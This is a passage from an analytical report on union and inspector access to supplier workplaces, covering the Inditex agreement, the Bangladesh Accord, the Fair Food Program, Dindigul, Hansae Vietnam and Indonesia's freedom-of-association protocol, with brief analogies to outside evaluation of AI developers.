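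By October 2017 the delegations had visited more than 100 factories in 12 countries. A hundred factories would be about 1.4% of the 6,959 workplaces in Inditex's supply chain in 2016, which had more than 1.8 million workers. Boix and Garrido say the visits were neither an audit system nor a survey, so nobody can use them to estimate how common violations are. Since 2021 the programme has included visits by local unions without the Spanish ones, which is the obvious way to reach more factories.

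CCOO's fifteen-year review lists results by type, including unpaid wages recovered in Bangladesh, Turkey, Cambodia and Myanmar, and union leaders reinstated in Turkey and Serbia in 2021. It gives examples rather than totals and does not separate what the visits found from what local unions had already reported.

### The River Rich dispute

The dispute at River Rich, a Cambodian knitwear factory that supplied Inditex and H&M, was an early test of whether a buyer and a global union federation could reach a settlement together. Gregoratti and Miller, in *International Framework Agreements for Workers' Rights?*, reconstructed the case from documents and interviews with unionists and ILO officials. They treat it as a test of the Inditex agreement, although both settlements were reached before that agreement was signed in October 2007.

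In late 2006 the factory had 1,748 workers, of whom 70% to 80% were on fixed-term contracts. On 29 October workers elected leaders for a branch of C.CAWDU, an independent Cambodian union. Over about the next three weeks, River Rich dismissed 117 workers, including 30 union leaders and members, saying that contracts had expired and production was low. Cambodia's Arbitration Council, a labour tribunal, issued a non-binding award in the factory's favour and recommended against giving the unionists their jobs back.

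H&M accepted the council's authority and did not intervene, but ITGLWF persuaded Inditex to bypass the award and negotiate. In February 2007 River Rich agreed to take back the 30 unionists and recognise the union, but then failed to do so. Workers held four strikes in May, the last involving about 1,000 people and 150 riot police. An alliance of labour groups campaigned against Zara and H&M by name. In June ITGLWF and both buyers met the factory, its parent company and the union, and they reached a settlement that held.

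Of the 30 unionists, 25 went back to the factory with about $1,100 each in back pay, and the other five had found work elsewhere. River Rich gave permanent contracts to its whole workforce, which had grown to 2,500 by 2009. The union, which had nearly been wiped out, grew fivefold to 1,553 members.

The case is weaker evidence for factory visits. An ILO programme already inspected River Rich, and both buyers ran their own audits, but the union raised the alarm. Buyer pressure alone did not fix the problem either, since the February deal did not work until workers went on strike and campaigners threatened the brands' reputations. It is also uncomfortable that Inditex overrode a tribunal set up to hear such disputes, because a buyer could use the same power against unions as well as for them.

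Three years later, nobody had provided the training in industrial relations that Inditex had agreed to finance, and union activists still complained of heat, dust and low pay. Orders from Inditex fell sharply during the financial crisis and stopped for much of 2010. River Rich laid off some permanent workers and brought in agency staff at busy times. Union leaders said they avoided confrontation because they feared the owner would move production to a sister factory.

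### What happens when the buyer leaves

The main objection to this kind of access, as River Rich illustrates, is that it depends on the buyer. Inditex can decline to renew the agreement, lose interest in enforcing it or order its jumpers elsewhere. A supplier with enough other customers can also drop Inditex. Gregoratti and Miller conclude that good labour relations established this way last only while the buyer takes a significant share of the factory's output. Threatening to withdraw orders is also a crude way to enforce the agreement, because the workers who reported a problem may lose their jobs if the buyer follows through.

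The unions reply that the purpose of access is to help workers build a union that no longer needs the buyer. They point to Topy Top, where another 400 workers joined the union within days of the reinstatements. Writing ten years later, Boix and Garrido describe that union as a mainstay of union organisation in Peru's clothing industry. At a shoe factory in Casablanca that Garrido Sotomayor visited in 2017, the union had signed up 96% of the 350 workers, had its own room on site and met workers two or three times a week. A union like that can notice a problem months before any delegation arrives. But it had established itself mainly through strikes and negotiation, so it is better evidence that factory unions are valuable than that framework agreements can create them.

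The unions also want more brands to sign. Most of the factories they visited supplied several brands, so if one buyer left, the unions could keep their access through another with the same obligations. By 2022 seven other clothing companies had signed similar agreements. The pandemic showed the limits of these agreements. After union pressure, Inditex committed to keeping the quantities and prices of its agreed orders, but other brands cut theirs, and some factories that supplied both Inditex and those brands still failed to pay wages.

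A legal duty could make access depend less on the buyer's goodwill. Sanguineti Raymond and Morato García (2026), in *El Acuerdo Marco Global de Inditex*, see the Inditex agreement as a forerunner of the European Union's 2024 directive on due diligence, and the agreement's factory visits as a model for applying the directive. But the directive was being renegotiated when they wrote.

As a more direct remedy, Gregoratti and Miller propose that unions bargain for long-term supply contracts between brands and factories. The 2019 agreement lists purchasing practices as a subject for joint training, but contains no promise to keep ordering from a factory that lets the union in. The unions' reply is therefore more convincing where workers have had time to organise before the orders move than in places like the 14 Tangier factories, where they had barely begun.

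## What does an enforceable contract add to access?

Unions that enter factories under the Inditex agreement depend largely on the company's goodwill. Other unions and labour groups have negotiated contracts that legally bind clothing brands or food companies more tightly. These contracts typically have an independent body inspect the companies' suppliers and take complaints from their workers. A supplier that obstructs the inspectors, punishes a worker for complaining or refuses to fix serious violations risks losing its orders.

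Supporters call this worker-driven social responsibility. Gladstone (2021), in *Worker Driven Social Responsibility Agreements*, argues that earlier company codes failed because nobody could enforce them and workers had little part in them. The new agreements address both problems by introducing inspections, hotlines, training and penalties together, which makes it hard to tell how much of any improvement comes from access.

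### The Bangladesh Accord

The largest of these agreements, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, followed the Rana Plaza collapse. Brands and unions signed it on 15 May 2013 for a five-year term, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh*.

Partners for Dignity & Rights' *Accord on Fire and Building* (2020) describes how the Accord worked. Its steering committee had three brand representatives, three union representatives and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, so neither group had a majority. Workers could report hazards through an independent complaints channel. The Accord published its inspection reports and a list of the factories it covered.

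Publication let workers and rival brands look up the hazards in a particular building. Apollo Research is much less free to publish what it learns from OpenAI's staff. Some of this difference is reasonable, because OpenAI's staff may share trade secrets, which a report of a blocked fire escape would not reveal.

Intengine's *Bangladesh Accord Member*, an undated account from partway through the programme, reports that inspections had found close to 100,000 safety violations in more than 1,600 factories, or roughly 60 per factory. The violations ranged from structural damage to unsafe escape routes. Seventeen buildings were so dangerous that everyone had to leave until the owners had renovated them.

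At that point factories had corrected about 50,000 of the violations, or half. The uncorrected half shows why access alone would not have been enough, because somebody still had to pay for the new doors and columns after the inspectors had written their reports. The Accord gave the brands binding obligations at this stage, whereas a brand that receives a bad social audit can take no action.

Brands and unions have renewed the arrangement several times. More than 175 companies joined the 2021 version, the International Accord, in its first year, according to International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. The current agreement for Bangladesh took effect on 1 November 2023, and International Accord's *Over 100 brands sign the Bangladesh Safety Agreement* reported 102 signatories. Fees for 2027 are subject to the agreement's renewal, according to a notice about them.

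A separate organisation, the RMG Sustainability Council, now runs the inspections, training and complaints system in Bangladesh and publishes the results. This handover was contentious, partly because the binding contract is between the brands and the unions. If the council inspected less thoroughly or published less, the unions could press the brands to act, but they would have no such contract with the council.

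Brands and unions have also extended the model to Pakistan. More than 100 brands signed up again when the renewed Pakistan Accord took effect on 1 January 2026, according to International Accord's *Brands and Trade Unions Extend Pakistan Accord for Continued Worker Safety Improvements*. The agreement runs to the end of 2026 and then renews automatically until the end of 2029.

### The Fair Food Program

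The Fair Food Program covers farms, mostly in the United States, and has published much more detail about its inspections. The Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a farmworkers' organisation in Florida, launched it in 2010. Fourteen large food buyers have signed binding agreements to favour farms in good standing, stop buying from any farm the programme suspends, and pay a premium that goes to the workers. The figures below come from the *2024 State of the Program Report* (2025) by the Fair Food Standards Council, the programme's own inspectorate, which is therefore reporting on farms it supervises.

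Its inspectors make announced and unannounced visits. They check payroll, safety and housing records, question managers and crew leaders, and interview at least half of the workers present. They talk to workers in the fields, on buses, by phone and in the camps where migrant workers live. A supervisor will find it harder to listen in on a phone call than on a conversation in the field. In the 2023–24 season they interviewed 2,807 workers on 81 farms, or about 35 per farm, compared with the union delegation's roughly five individual interviews per factory in Tangier.

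In each of their first two years in the programme, nearly 20% of growers had systemic violations of the rules on cooperation, in which managers or supervisors coached workers, intimidated them or otherwise made a normal audit impossible. The council then required the farm's managers to meet the affected workers, apologise and assure them that they could speak freely. Growers that refused risked probation or suspension. After the first two seasons, systemic violations of this kind fell by 85%.

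Probably the clearest thing a contract adds is protection for the quality of access, because it can penalize interference with inspections as well as the violations inspectors find. An ordinary auditor who suspects that workers were coached can note it in a report, but the factory may suffer no consequences. Under the Fair Food Program, interfering with an interview is a violation, and a grower that does it can lose its customers.

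Between visits, workers can call a hotline at any hour. The programme received over 4,000 complaints between November 2011 and September 2024. Investigators confirmed a violation in 32% of them and judged 15% to be invalid. In another 31%, they did not confirm a violation but the grower agreed to a solution. Most of the rest were outside the programme's scope, gave too little detail to investigate or only passed on information.

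Workers prefer the outside channel. In 2023–24 they took 231 complaints to the council and 14 to growers, even though growers must run their own complaints systems. Retaliation also seems to have become less common. After four seasons in the programme, 91% of farms had no further findings of retaliation, and none of the findings at the other farms involved a dismissal. Some retaliation may still go unreported, but workers can report it through the outside channel.

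The council has rarely used its strongest penalty, suspension. It suspended growers eight times in 13 seasons, six of them in the first three, and never suspended the same grower twice. It has not put anyone on probation since the 2017–18 season. The council says the threat is now enough, but the suspension figures could also mean that inspectors have become more lenient towards growers they know well. The council itself describes strong working relationships with growers' staff.

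Growers' average compliance score rises from 54 out of 100 when they join to 83 after two seasons and 91 after six. Their average score on wages and hours rises from 39 to 93 over six seasons. The later averages cover only growers that stayed, which probably raises them a little. The council also publishes less favourable results. After five years, workers at only about 60% of growers said that toilets and drinking water were consistently clean and accessible.

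Before the programme began, auditors from a food industry organisation visited Florida tomato farms and announced that they had found no slave labour. Later that day, according to the council, workers whose boss had chained and beaten them escaped from a locked truck, and their identity cards showed that they had worked on some of the farms the auditors had visited. Since the programme started, the council has found one case of forced labour on participating farms, in 2016. The grower had hired a supervisor without checking the programme's list of people banned from those farms.

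### Lesotho and Dindigul

Two other agreements deal with sexual harassment, which social audits rarely record. Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Labour Movement Ecosystems and Gendered Bargaining*, writes that brands' audits either fail to detect it or fail to report it. She helped negotiate one of the two agreements, so she is not a neutral source, but her account is consistent with the low counts in the audit data.

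In Lesotho, the Worker Rights Consortium (WRC), a US labour-rights monitor, investigated three factories that made jeans for Levi's, Wrangler and The Children's Place. DW reported the WRC's main finding, that managers coerced women into sex by threatening their jobs. The factories' Taiwanese owner, Nien Hsing Textile, agreed to negotiate after seeing the evidence.

The result was a set of agreements on 15 August 2019 between Nien Hsing, three brands, five local unions and women's groups, and three US labour organisations. They covered factories with more than 10,000 workers, according to the Worker Rights Consortium's *Leading apparel brands, trade unions, and women’s rights organizations sign binding agreements* (2019). The brands made their orders conditional on Nien Hsing's cooperation. The Worker Rights Consortium explained that an independent body would investigate complaints and could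 order punishments up to dismissal. This power to punish is unusual because factory managers would otherwise decide whether to punish their own colleagues.

The agreement in Dindigul, in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, followed the murder of Jeyasre Kathiravel, a 21-year-old worker at Natchi Apparel, a factory owned by Eastman Exports. Kathiravel was a Dalit, a member of the group at the bottom of the Hindu caste system. A supervisor at the factory killed her in January 2021. The Worker Rights Consortium (WRC) then investigated and found pervasive harassment and two other violent deaths of women workers that appeared to be linked to their jobs, according to the WRC's *The Dindigul Agreement to Eliminate Gender-Based Violence and Harassment*.

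In April 2022 Eastman signed an agreement with the Tamil Nadu Textile and Common Labour Union (TTCU), a local union led by Dalit women. H&M, Gap and PVH, the owner of Calvin Klein, signed related agreements that year requiring them to make their business with Eastman conditional on its compliance. The programme covers about 5,000 workers. According to a *Fact Sheet* on the agreement, many are 18 to 22 years old, come from other states and live in company-owned dormitories. A visitor would find it hard to speak with them away from their employer.

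Before the agreement, management had banned the union from the factories. Late in the negotiations, TTCU's leaders made their first formal visit, and they and the managers announced together that workers were free to join a union. Since then the union has had a regular presence:

- The union selects and trains shop-floor monitors, ordinary workers who look out for harassment on their own production lines. The agreement provides for one per 25 workers.
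- Union staff come to the factories at regular times and talk to workers as shifts change.
- Union leaders and factory managers meet every week to settle complaints.
- A committee of brands, unions and the supplier can enforce a decision if the local channels fail.

Standow, Shivakumar and Rakini (2026), in *Local Worker Representation as a Catalyst for Effective Grievance Mechanisms*, describe how the union, of which Rakini is president, won workers' trust. Union staff met workers in their homes and villages, where workers could talk more freely than at the factory. They also helped with small problems, such as lost school fees. The union keeps complainants' names and staff numbers out of the records it shares with the brands and the supplier. When senior managers wanted to discuss complaints against themselves in private, the union insisted on meeting in the open, under a neem tree outside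 the factory.

Just Style reported that workers raised 185 complaints between April and December 2022, 23 of them about gender-based violence or harassment, and that the parties resolved 98%. The unions and their allies collected these data themselves, with Eastman's help. The programme had trained 58 monitors by then, but one for every 25 workers would require about 200.

Independent researchers at Cornell University reached similar conclusions about the second year after examining both the process and the results (Jerrentrup and Kuruvilla, 2024, *Dindigul Agreement to Eliminate Gender-based Violence and Harassment Year 2 Progress Report*). All the workers interviewed knew about the complaints system and expected it to treat them confidentially and without reprisals. The US government also lifted a ban on imports from the supplier after customs officials accepted that the company had dealt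 with signs of forced labour.

The 98% resolution rate covers only the complaints that workers made. The workers' trust in the system is better evidence, because workers who trust it are less likely to stay silent about problems.

### What did access contribute?

In both Lesotho and Dindigul, outside investigators uncovered the harassment before anyone signed a binding agreement. The contracts helped correct it by adding a continuing right to return, channels for new complaints, and a reason for the supplier to act on them.

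A contract achieves little without access, as Florida's tomato farms show. By 2010 the Coalition of Immokalee Workers had binding agreements with nearly a dozen large buyers, but the growers refused to take part and nothing changed on their farms. The coalition's programme began to work only when the growers gave it access.

Access can also fall short without a suitable contract. Bhattacharjee describes a newer agreement in Central Java, Indonesia, at two factories that make clothes for the sports company Fanatics. Unions at both factories already had collective agreements with management, which gave them much more than a right to visit. Yet when women complained to the WRC, it found a pattern of harassment. Many of these unions had little experience of dealing with harassment, so the problem may have been a lack of expertise as well as leverage.

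Training seems to do little on its own. The Asia Floor Wage Alliance, a union alliance that Bhattacharjee helped to found, found that most workers had never heard of brands' own training programmes. Even in Dindigul, one-off sessions and legalistic presentations about rights failed to build trust, according to Standow and colleagues. Workers were more likely to come forward after a colleague told them that her complaint had succeeded. The effect of education is therefore hard to separate from that of the complaints system, because much of what workers learned came from successful complaints.

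In an experiment in Bangladesh, Boudreau, an economist at Columbia University, tested one part of the package separately. She studied what happened when buyers enforced a legal requirement for worker safety committees at 41 suppliers. Compliance with the law improved significantly, but safety and awareness improved only a little, so enforcement can evidently make a factory set up a committee without making it useful. Well-managed factories accounted for the gains. Badly managed ones did not improve at all, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs.

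No experiment like the one in Gujarat has tested the Fair Food methods together. Every Fair Food farm gets inspections, a hotline, training and the threat of suspension, and the Fair Food Standards Council's scores have no control group. The council argues that none of its methods is sufficient alone. This is plausible, because workers cannot always see a systematic payroll problem that inspectors could find in the records, and they need the hotline on most days, when inspectors are absent.

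A further complication in Dindigul is that the union had the workers' trust before it had access. It had spent years in the villages, helping women with domestic violence and other problems. An unfamiliar inspector with the same right of entry might have heard much less. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *India* (2025) summarises a later assessment by Kuruvilla, who judged the agreement a success but thought it unclear whether it could work elsewhere.

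The penalty for obstruction may be the most useful part to copy for AI developers. Large customers could agree to stop buying from a developer that coached its staff before interviews or punished an engineer for speaking to an evaluator. But they would need a good alternative supplier and enough combined spending for the developer to care. A leading AI company has a much stronger bargaining position than Florida's tomato growers, who faced a market dominated by a handful of buyers.

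### Cost, coverage and lost orders

Outside Bangladesh and Pakistan, these agreements reach few workers. The Fair Food Program has grown quickly and now operates in 23 US states, Chile and South Africa, but it covers only a little over 20,000 workers. ProPublica called Pacific, a large tomato grower in the programme, a "rare outlier" in an industry where many farms have resisted such reforms. Re:Structure Lab's *Scale of WSR Impacts* acknowledges the common complaint that agreements typically cover one worksite or a handful, and proposes a broader measure of their reach, based on a survey of 1,098 garment workers in Dindigul and the surrounding regions.

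Inspections this thorough are also expensive. When more than two dozen farms joined the Fair Food Program, the Howard G. Buffett Foundation pledged $3.2 million to help bring them in and monitor them, or somewhat over $100,000 per farm. The US Department of Agriculture awarded participating farms over $15 million in grants. It is not clear how many farms would have joined without this money.

The Dindigul Agreement may be cheaper. *GLJ Investor Guidance on Dindigul Agreement* (2025) puts its cost well below that of external audits, because the union and management do much of the work themselves in meetings. But Global Labor Justice, which published the guidance, is a party to the agreement and was trying to persuade investors. The guidance is also a little careless with its figures on the business benefits, giving the fall in staff turnover as 65% in one place and 67% in another.

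None of this fully solves the problem of buyers leaving. A contract can require a brand to stop ordering from suppliers that break the rules without requiring it to keep ordering from those that follow them. The Fair Food agreements partly address this by requiring buyers to favour farms in good standing. In Dindigul, workers trusted the complaints system by the second year, but employment at the factories was falling and brands were sourcing less from them, according to Asia Garment Hub's *How the Dindigul Agreement is Transforming Workplaces and Facing New Challenges*. The agreement had a three-year term, and Global Labor Justice urged investors to press H&M, Gap and PVH to renew both the programme and their sourcing commitments before June 2025.

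## How much more do private interviews reveal?

Low counts of union and harassment violations suggest that workers keep a good deal from auditors. Investigators tried both audits and private interviews at Hansae Vietnam, a Korean-owned clothing complex in Ho Chi Minh City, so comparing their findings can show how much more workers say in private. The complex had 12 factory buildings, each with its own management, and about 8,500 workers, who made clothes for Nike, Gap, H&M, Inditex, Walmart and others.

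### Twenty-six inspections in a year

Hansae's customers inspected the complex 26 times in 2015. Hansae said the inspectors had reported no serious breaches of the customers' codes, according to a recommendation by Etikkrådet, the council that advises Norway's sovereign wealth fund on ethics (*Tilrådning om utelukkelse av Hansae Yes24 Holdings Co. Ltd*, 2017). Brown (2016), a safety specialist who later inspected the complex, points out that none of these audits is public, so outsiders cannot check what the inspectors found.

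Auditors had noticed some of the problems, so the failure in those cases was mainly in correcting them. Better Work, an inspection programme of the International Labour Organization and the International Finance Corporation, had assessed Hansae since 2009 and criticised its fire safety and its limits on union freedom in several annual reports. Brown and a colleague also noted that earlier audits had reported numerous safety hazards.

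### The dispute over access

About 800 workers in Building 5 went on strike in October 2015, and again in November. Nike made clothing with university logos there and had to follow the universities' labour codes. It told the universities that a manager who did not speak Vietnamese had miscommunicated about a bonus. The WRC, which investigates factories on behalf of universities, asked Nike to get it access to the complex. Nike refused for nine months, but helped the Fair Labor Association (FLA) get in during that time.

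The WRC therefore worked from outside. By the end of April 2016, its staff and local investigators had interviewed 25 workers from eight of the buildings, in strict confidence and in places the workers chose.

The workers also explained why an auditor might have heard less. Managers told them to say only positive things to auditors. Before a visit, managers unlocked doors, lowered the temperature and made everyone wear masks and gloves. One woman said she could never have spoken so candidly at work.

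### What the interviews found

In a preliminary report that May, the Worker Rights Consortium (2016) described verbal abuse, forced overtime, restrictions on using the toilet, denial of sick leave and the dismissal of pregnant workers. A manager in Building 5 had banned yawning and issued disciplinary warnings for it. Workers in all eight buildings said that colleagues fainted from heat and overwork, and three of the 25 had themselves recently collapsed.

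The WRC listed six other problems on which it had some evidence but could not reach a finding without entering the complex: unpaid work during lunch breaks, padlocked exits, refusal of family leave, unsafe food, forced resignations and physical abuse. Nike dropped its opposition to access in July, after Georgetown University and the University of Washington intervened, and the WRC inspected the complex with the FLA on 13 and 14 October.

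The Worker Rights Consortium's *Factory Assessment Hansae Vietnam Co., Ltd. (Vietnam)* (2016), published in December, reported violations in all six of the areas left unresolved in May. By then the consortium had interviewed 35 workers and six managers. Investigators had learned from the private interviews where to look, but they needed to check records and inspect the buildings to establish much of what had happened.

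The inspection also uncovered dangers that the May report had not mentioned. Brown and his colleague listed 41 health and safety problems. For example, workers sprayed acetone, a flammable solvent, directly beneath lights that were not explosion-proof. Workers may not recognise a hazard like this, so even private interviews may not reveal it.

### What the comparison proves

The Hansae case shows that serious violations can persist through dozens of inspections and that workers will describe them to an outsider they trust. It does not show how much of the difference in findings was due to privacy, because the later investigators also had more time, wider briefs and better leads.

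The Fair Labor Association's (FLA's) two inquiries illustrate the problem. For the first, it hired Global Standards, a Vietnamese monitoring organisation, which held 28 interviews on site and 15 off site in March 2016. Global Standards was asked mainly to investigate the strikes and the bonus, but could also follow up other allegations. The FLA's *Summary Report Third Party Complaint Hansae Vietnam (Vietnam)* (2016) lists unpaid lunchtime work, closed exits and toilet restrictions among its main findings, but not fainting, bribes for jobs or pregnancy discrimination.

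In July, with full access and a larger team, the Fair Labor Association (2016) recorded 30 findings, which it broke down into 177 smaller ones. These included payments to supervisors for jobs and the non-renewal of pregnant workers' contracts. The complaint that prompted this visit cited the WRC's report, so the team knew what to look for. A thorough inspection with good leads can evidently find many of the same violations. Some of the earlier auditors may have had too little time to find them, or may have kept quiet to please a client.

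The Hansae case also doesn't show the average gap between what audits and private interviews find. The WRC and the FLA investigate after complaints, and Hansae had just had two strikes. A typical factory may have fewer hidden violations, or its workers may be too frightened to complain. Estimating the gap would require a random sample of factories, each with an ordinary audit and a set of private interviews at about the same time.

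### The protocol Nike accepted

Nike's consent to the October visit did not cover its other factories. Students at Georgetown occupied the university president's office, and the university let its contract with Nike expire, according to the International Labor Rights Forum's *Nike Signs Factory Access Agreement*. In August 2017 Nike accepted a protocol for the factories that make its university clothing, as part of a new licence with Georgetown. The Worker Rights Consortium's *Protocol for WRC Investigations of Nike Supplier Factories* (2017) sets out the terms:

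- Nike must use its best efforts, including "all available economic leverage including exit", to get the WRC in within 15 days of a written request, or 21 in extraordinary circumstances.
- The WRC may take photographs, copy documents, interview workers and managers, and come back to check that the factory has corrected violations.
- Nike shares the records of earlier audits as far as possible.
- Nike's staff may be in the factory during the investigation, but the WRC may hold interviews in private "when necessary" to protect workers' identities.
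- The WRC must give Nike a detailed summary of its findings before it publishes them, except in an emergency, and may always publish its own recommendations.

The right to private interviews improves on the Inditex agreement, which has no clause on interviews. Sharing old audits is also useful, since it would let the WRC make the comparison that nobody could make properly at Hansae. But 15 days gives a factory plenty of time to unlock doors and coach staff. The WRC can partly address this by interviewing workers off site first, and Nike must keep the reasons for a request confidential if the WRC asks.

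A buyer's threat to leave can push a supplier to fix violations, but the buyer can lose that leverage once it leaves. Hansae paid workers $750,000 in back pay and reinstated women it had dismissed for being pregnant, according to the Worker Rights Consortium's *Factory* (2017), a summary of the case. But Hansae refused to do anything more after Nike stopped doing business with it, and some violations remained uncorrected.

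### How candour affects detection

A simple model shows why privacy could matter so much. Suppose that a share k of the staff know about a violation, and that each of them would tell an interviewer with probability q. A randomly chosen worker then reveals it with probability kq. The chance that n interviews all fail to reveal it is (1 − kq)^n, so the chance of detecting it is:

1 − (1 − kq)^n

The following inputs are illustrative, as nobody has measured them. Suppose one worker in ten knows about the violation and the investigator interviews 20 people. If half of those who know would talk (q = 0.5), the chance of detection is about 64%. If the investigator cannot offer privacy and fear reduces that share to one in 20 (q = 0.05), the chance is about 10%. Getting back to 64% would then take about 205 interviews, roughly ten times as many.

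Interviews can miss a violation that very few people know about, even if some of them are willing to talk. If only 1% of staff know about a violation and half of them would talk, 20 interviews again have only a 10% chance of revealing it. This could easily happen if one small team at an AI developer cut a safety test short. In that case, an investigator would learn more by interviewing members of that team than by sampling the whole workforce. The Fair Food Program instead interviews at least half the workers present.

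The model also treats each worker's decision to talk as independent, although a manager who coaches the staff may silence all of them at once. Suppose that q is 0.5 at half of all factories and 0.05 at the rest. Then 200 interviews would almost always detect the violation at the first group of factories but only about 63% of the time at the second, or 82% overall. Using the average q of 0.275 in the formula would give more than 99%.

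The figures from Hansae suggest that the earlier auditors should have heard about the fainting. Three of the WRC's first 25 interviewees had recently fainted. If those 25 were a fair sample, 20 equally candid interviews would have had a 92% chance of including at least one worker who had recently fainted. If the auditors really heard nothing, workers were probably much less candid with them, or the auditors did not ask.

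### What a clean report is worth

A check that often misses violations provides little reassurance when it finds none. For example, if 100 of 200 factories have a particular violation, a check that catches 20% of violations and never raises a false alarm will give a clean report to 80 factories with the violation and all 100 without it. A factory with a clean report therefore still has a 44% chance of having the violation (80 out of 180), only slightly below the 50% chance before the check. If the check catches 80% of violations, the chance falls to 17% (20 out of 120).

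This applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. If the probability of a violation starts at 50%, a clean report from a check that catches a share d of violations lowers it to (1 − d)/(2 − d). The 20 interviews with frightened people in the example above would lower it only to about 47%.

Repeating the check helps only if the misses are independent. If each of 26 inspections had a separate 20% chance of catching a violation, 26 clean reports would reduce the probability of a violation to about 0.3%. But if they all missed it for the same reason, such as a manager having told everybody what to say, the probability would stay close to the 44% that remains after one clean report. A long record of clean audits may therefore give outsiders little more evidence than a single one.

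### When workers are wrong

Interviews can also raise false alarms, which weaken reports of violations more than clean reports. If half of the factories have violations, and a check catches 80% of those but also reports a violation at 10% of the factories that have none, then 89% of reported violations are real. If the check catches only 20%, with the same false-alarm rate, 67% are real.

Some workers at Hansae were sincere but mistaken. Many in Building 5 blamed their new manager for the loss of a quarterly bonus that the old manager had apparently led them to expect. Global Standards' *Independent Investigation at Hansae Vietnam for FLA* (2016) checked this belief against the building's accounts. Profits had been above the 10% target in July and August, but a September loss reduced the quarter's figure to 4.7%. The building had not earned the bonus in any quarter of 2014 or 2015, and it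 did better on average in the new manager's first six months than in the same months a year earlier. The workers were reliable about what had happened to them, such as the ban on bringing ice to work, but less reliable about why profits had fallen, which they could not see. The accounts came from management, so they were not a fully independent check.

Rumour is harder to spot, because it can look like agreement between witnesses. Workers said many people had submitted written grievances before the strikes, while management could show only two letters. Most of those interviewed had not written one but knew or had heard of someone who had. Ten people who have heard the same story provide little more evidence than one such person. The WRC's finding that roughly 60% of its interviewees knew about fainting has this weakness, because it combines people who had fainted, people who had seen it happen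 and people who called it common knowledge.

The interviewees were also self-selected. Without the company's records, the WRC could not draw a random sample from a staff list, and the people willing to meet investigators after a strike may have had more to complain about than their colleagues. Yet because five of the 35 workers interviewed had paid bribes for their jobs, the WRC estimated that more than 1,000 workers across the complex had done so. It made a similar estimate for fainting from three cases out of 35. Even in a random sample, three out of 35 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 23%. The interviews are good evidence that bribery and fainting occurred, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of how common either was.

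Deliberate lies are possible too, since many workers in Building 5 wanted the new manager removed. No investigator reported catching a worker in one, but a motive like this is a good reason to check what workers say against something else. The Worker Rights Consortium did so for several of its findings:

| What workers said | What investigators checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The buildings were too hot | 62 temperature and humidity readings in seven buildings | Average above the 32°C limit in four, in a cooler part of the year |
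| Colleagues fainted | The clinic's logbooks and monthly summaries | Summaries listed two cases as low blood sugar and a digestive disorder; another was missing from the logbook |
| Managers padlocked exits | The doors | Unlocked during the visit, but some had fittings for padlocks |
| Managers forced people to resign | Personnel and time records | Some time records faked to make resignations look voluntary |
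| Pregnant workers lost their contracts | Hansae's account of 29 contracts | 25 renewed; the reason for the other four disputed |

The padlocks show how testimony can explain ambiguous physical evidence. An auditor might have seen nothing suspicious in a hasp on an unlocked door, but a manager in Building 12 insisted that the hasps were there to stop employees from leaving without permission.

The dispute over pregnant workers is less clear. The 25 renewals suggest that Hansae had no blanket policy of getting rid of them, but not that it treated the other four fairly. A better test would compare their renewal rate with that of other workers, though it would still leave out women whom managers had pressured to resign beforehand. Hansae's later decision to reinstate women supports the workers' account. The WRC was less careful with testimony from workers who had not heard of a practice. It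 usually suggested that conditions differed between buildings, which is plausible in a complex with 12 sets of managers but could explain away almost any contradictory testimony.

Strict standards of proof make violations harder to detect. In the model above, requiring two workers to report a violation independently would cut the chance of detection from 64% to 26% if half of those who know would talk, and from 10% to less than half a percent if only one in 20 would. Investigators who can see records can avoid much of this loss by treating one worker's account as a lead and looking for the second source in a logbook or a payroll.

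Some questions remain disputed even then. In 2020, migrant workers at Hong Seng Knitting, another Nike supplier, signed forms giving up wages, but the forms could not show whether the workers had felt free to refuse. The WRC concluded that the factory had coerced them, while the FLA concluded that they had agreed willingly, according to *Justifications for migrant worker abuse in Nike supply chain*, a statement by the Clean Clothes Campaign, a campaign group that sides with the WRC.

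## Are access rights used where independent unions are weak?

Unions hold many of the access rights described so far, so these rights may achieve little where unions and other workers' bodies independent of management and the state are weak or absent. Without such a body, there may be nobody on site who knows that the right exists and asks for a visit, or who checks a month after the visit whether managers kept their promises.

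Fear can also keep workers from using a right. Fair Wear, a group that promotes a labour code for clothing factories, reports in *Mapping Social Dialogue in Apparel* (2021) that union leaders estimate about 60% of Indonesia's garment workers are on short-term contracts. These workers are reluctant to join a union because they might lose their contracts. An employer can let a short contract run out, and it is hard to prove that this was retaliation.

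Visitors may also mistake a union run by management or the state for an independent one. Under Suharto, Indonesia's authoritarian ruler until 1998, the only union workers could join was the state-backed SPSI. In many factories they became members automatically and had no say in who led it, and SPSI officials sometimes called in the army to suppress unrest. *Orchestration from Below* (Rennie, Connor et al., 2017) found that SPSI and the unions that broke away from it, known as legacy unions, still had most of the members. Legacy unions commonly obstruct independent ones. A clause that gives access to "the union" could therefore let in one that is not independent.

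### The Indonesian protocol

Indonesia is a useful test because independent unions are legal there but mostly small. Campaigners targeted sportswear brands before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, and an Adidas representative responded by proposing talks in Indonesia. Five Indonesian unions began negotiating with the brands and their suppliers in November 2009. The unions also wanted to discuss wages and job security, but the brands would negotiate only on freedom of association.

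The result was the Freedom of Association Protocol of June 2011. Adidas, Nike, Puma and several of their main suppliers signed first, and by September Pentland, Asics and New Balance had agreed to join, as IndustriALL (2011) reported. Three more brands signed in December 2017. Oxfam Australia's *Freedom of Association Protocol* (2011), an English translation, sets out the terms:

- A union with 10 to 500 members gets at least one official released from work on full pay and another on a rota. Larger unions get more.
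- The factory provides a furnished office and a noticeboard, and the union may fly its flag level with the national one.
- Officials of outside unions may visit as guests of the factory's own union, under the factory's rules.
- Managers may not demote, transfer, dismiss or otherwise intimidate people for union work.
- The factory and the union must conclude a collective agreement within six months of the union's formation.
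- A factory committee and a national committee supervise the Protocol and settle disputes.

Suharto came to power amid massacres of suspected communists, and many workers still fear that label. Flying the union's flag beside the national one shows them that the union is legitimate.

Most of these terms apply only where a union already exists. Indonesian law requires ten members to form one, and the Protocol gives a union paid time as soon as it reaches that size. The Protocol does much less to help anyone recruit the first ten, because outside organisers can enter only as guests of an existing union.

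### Which factories applied it?

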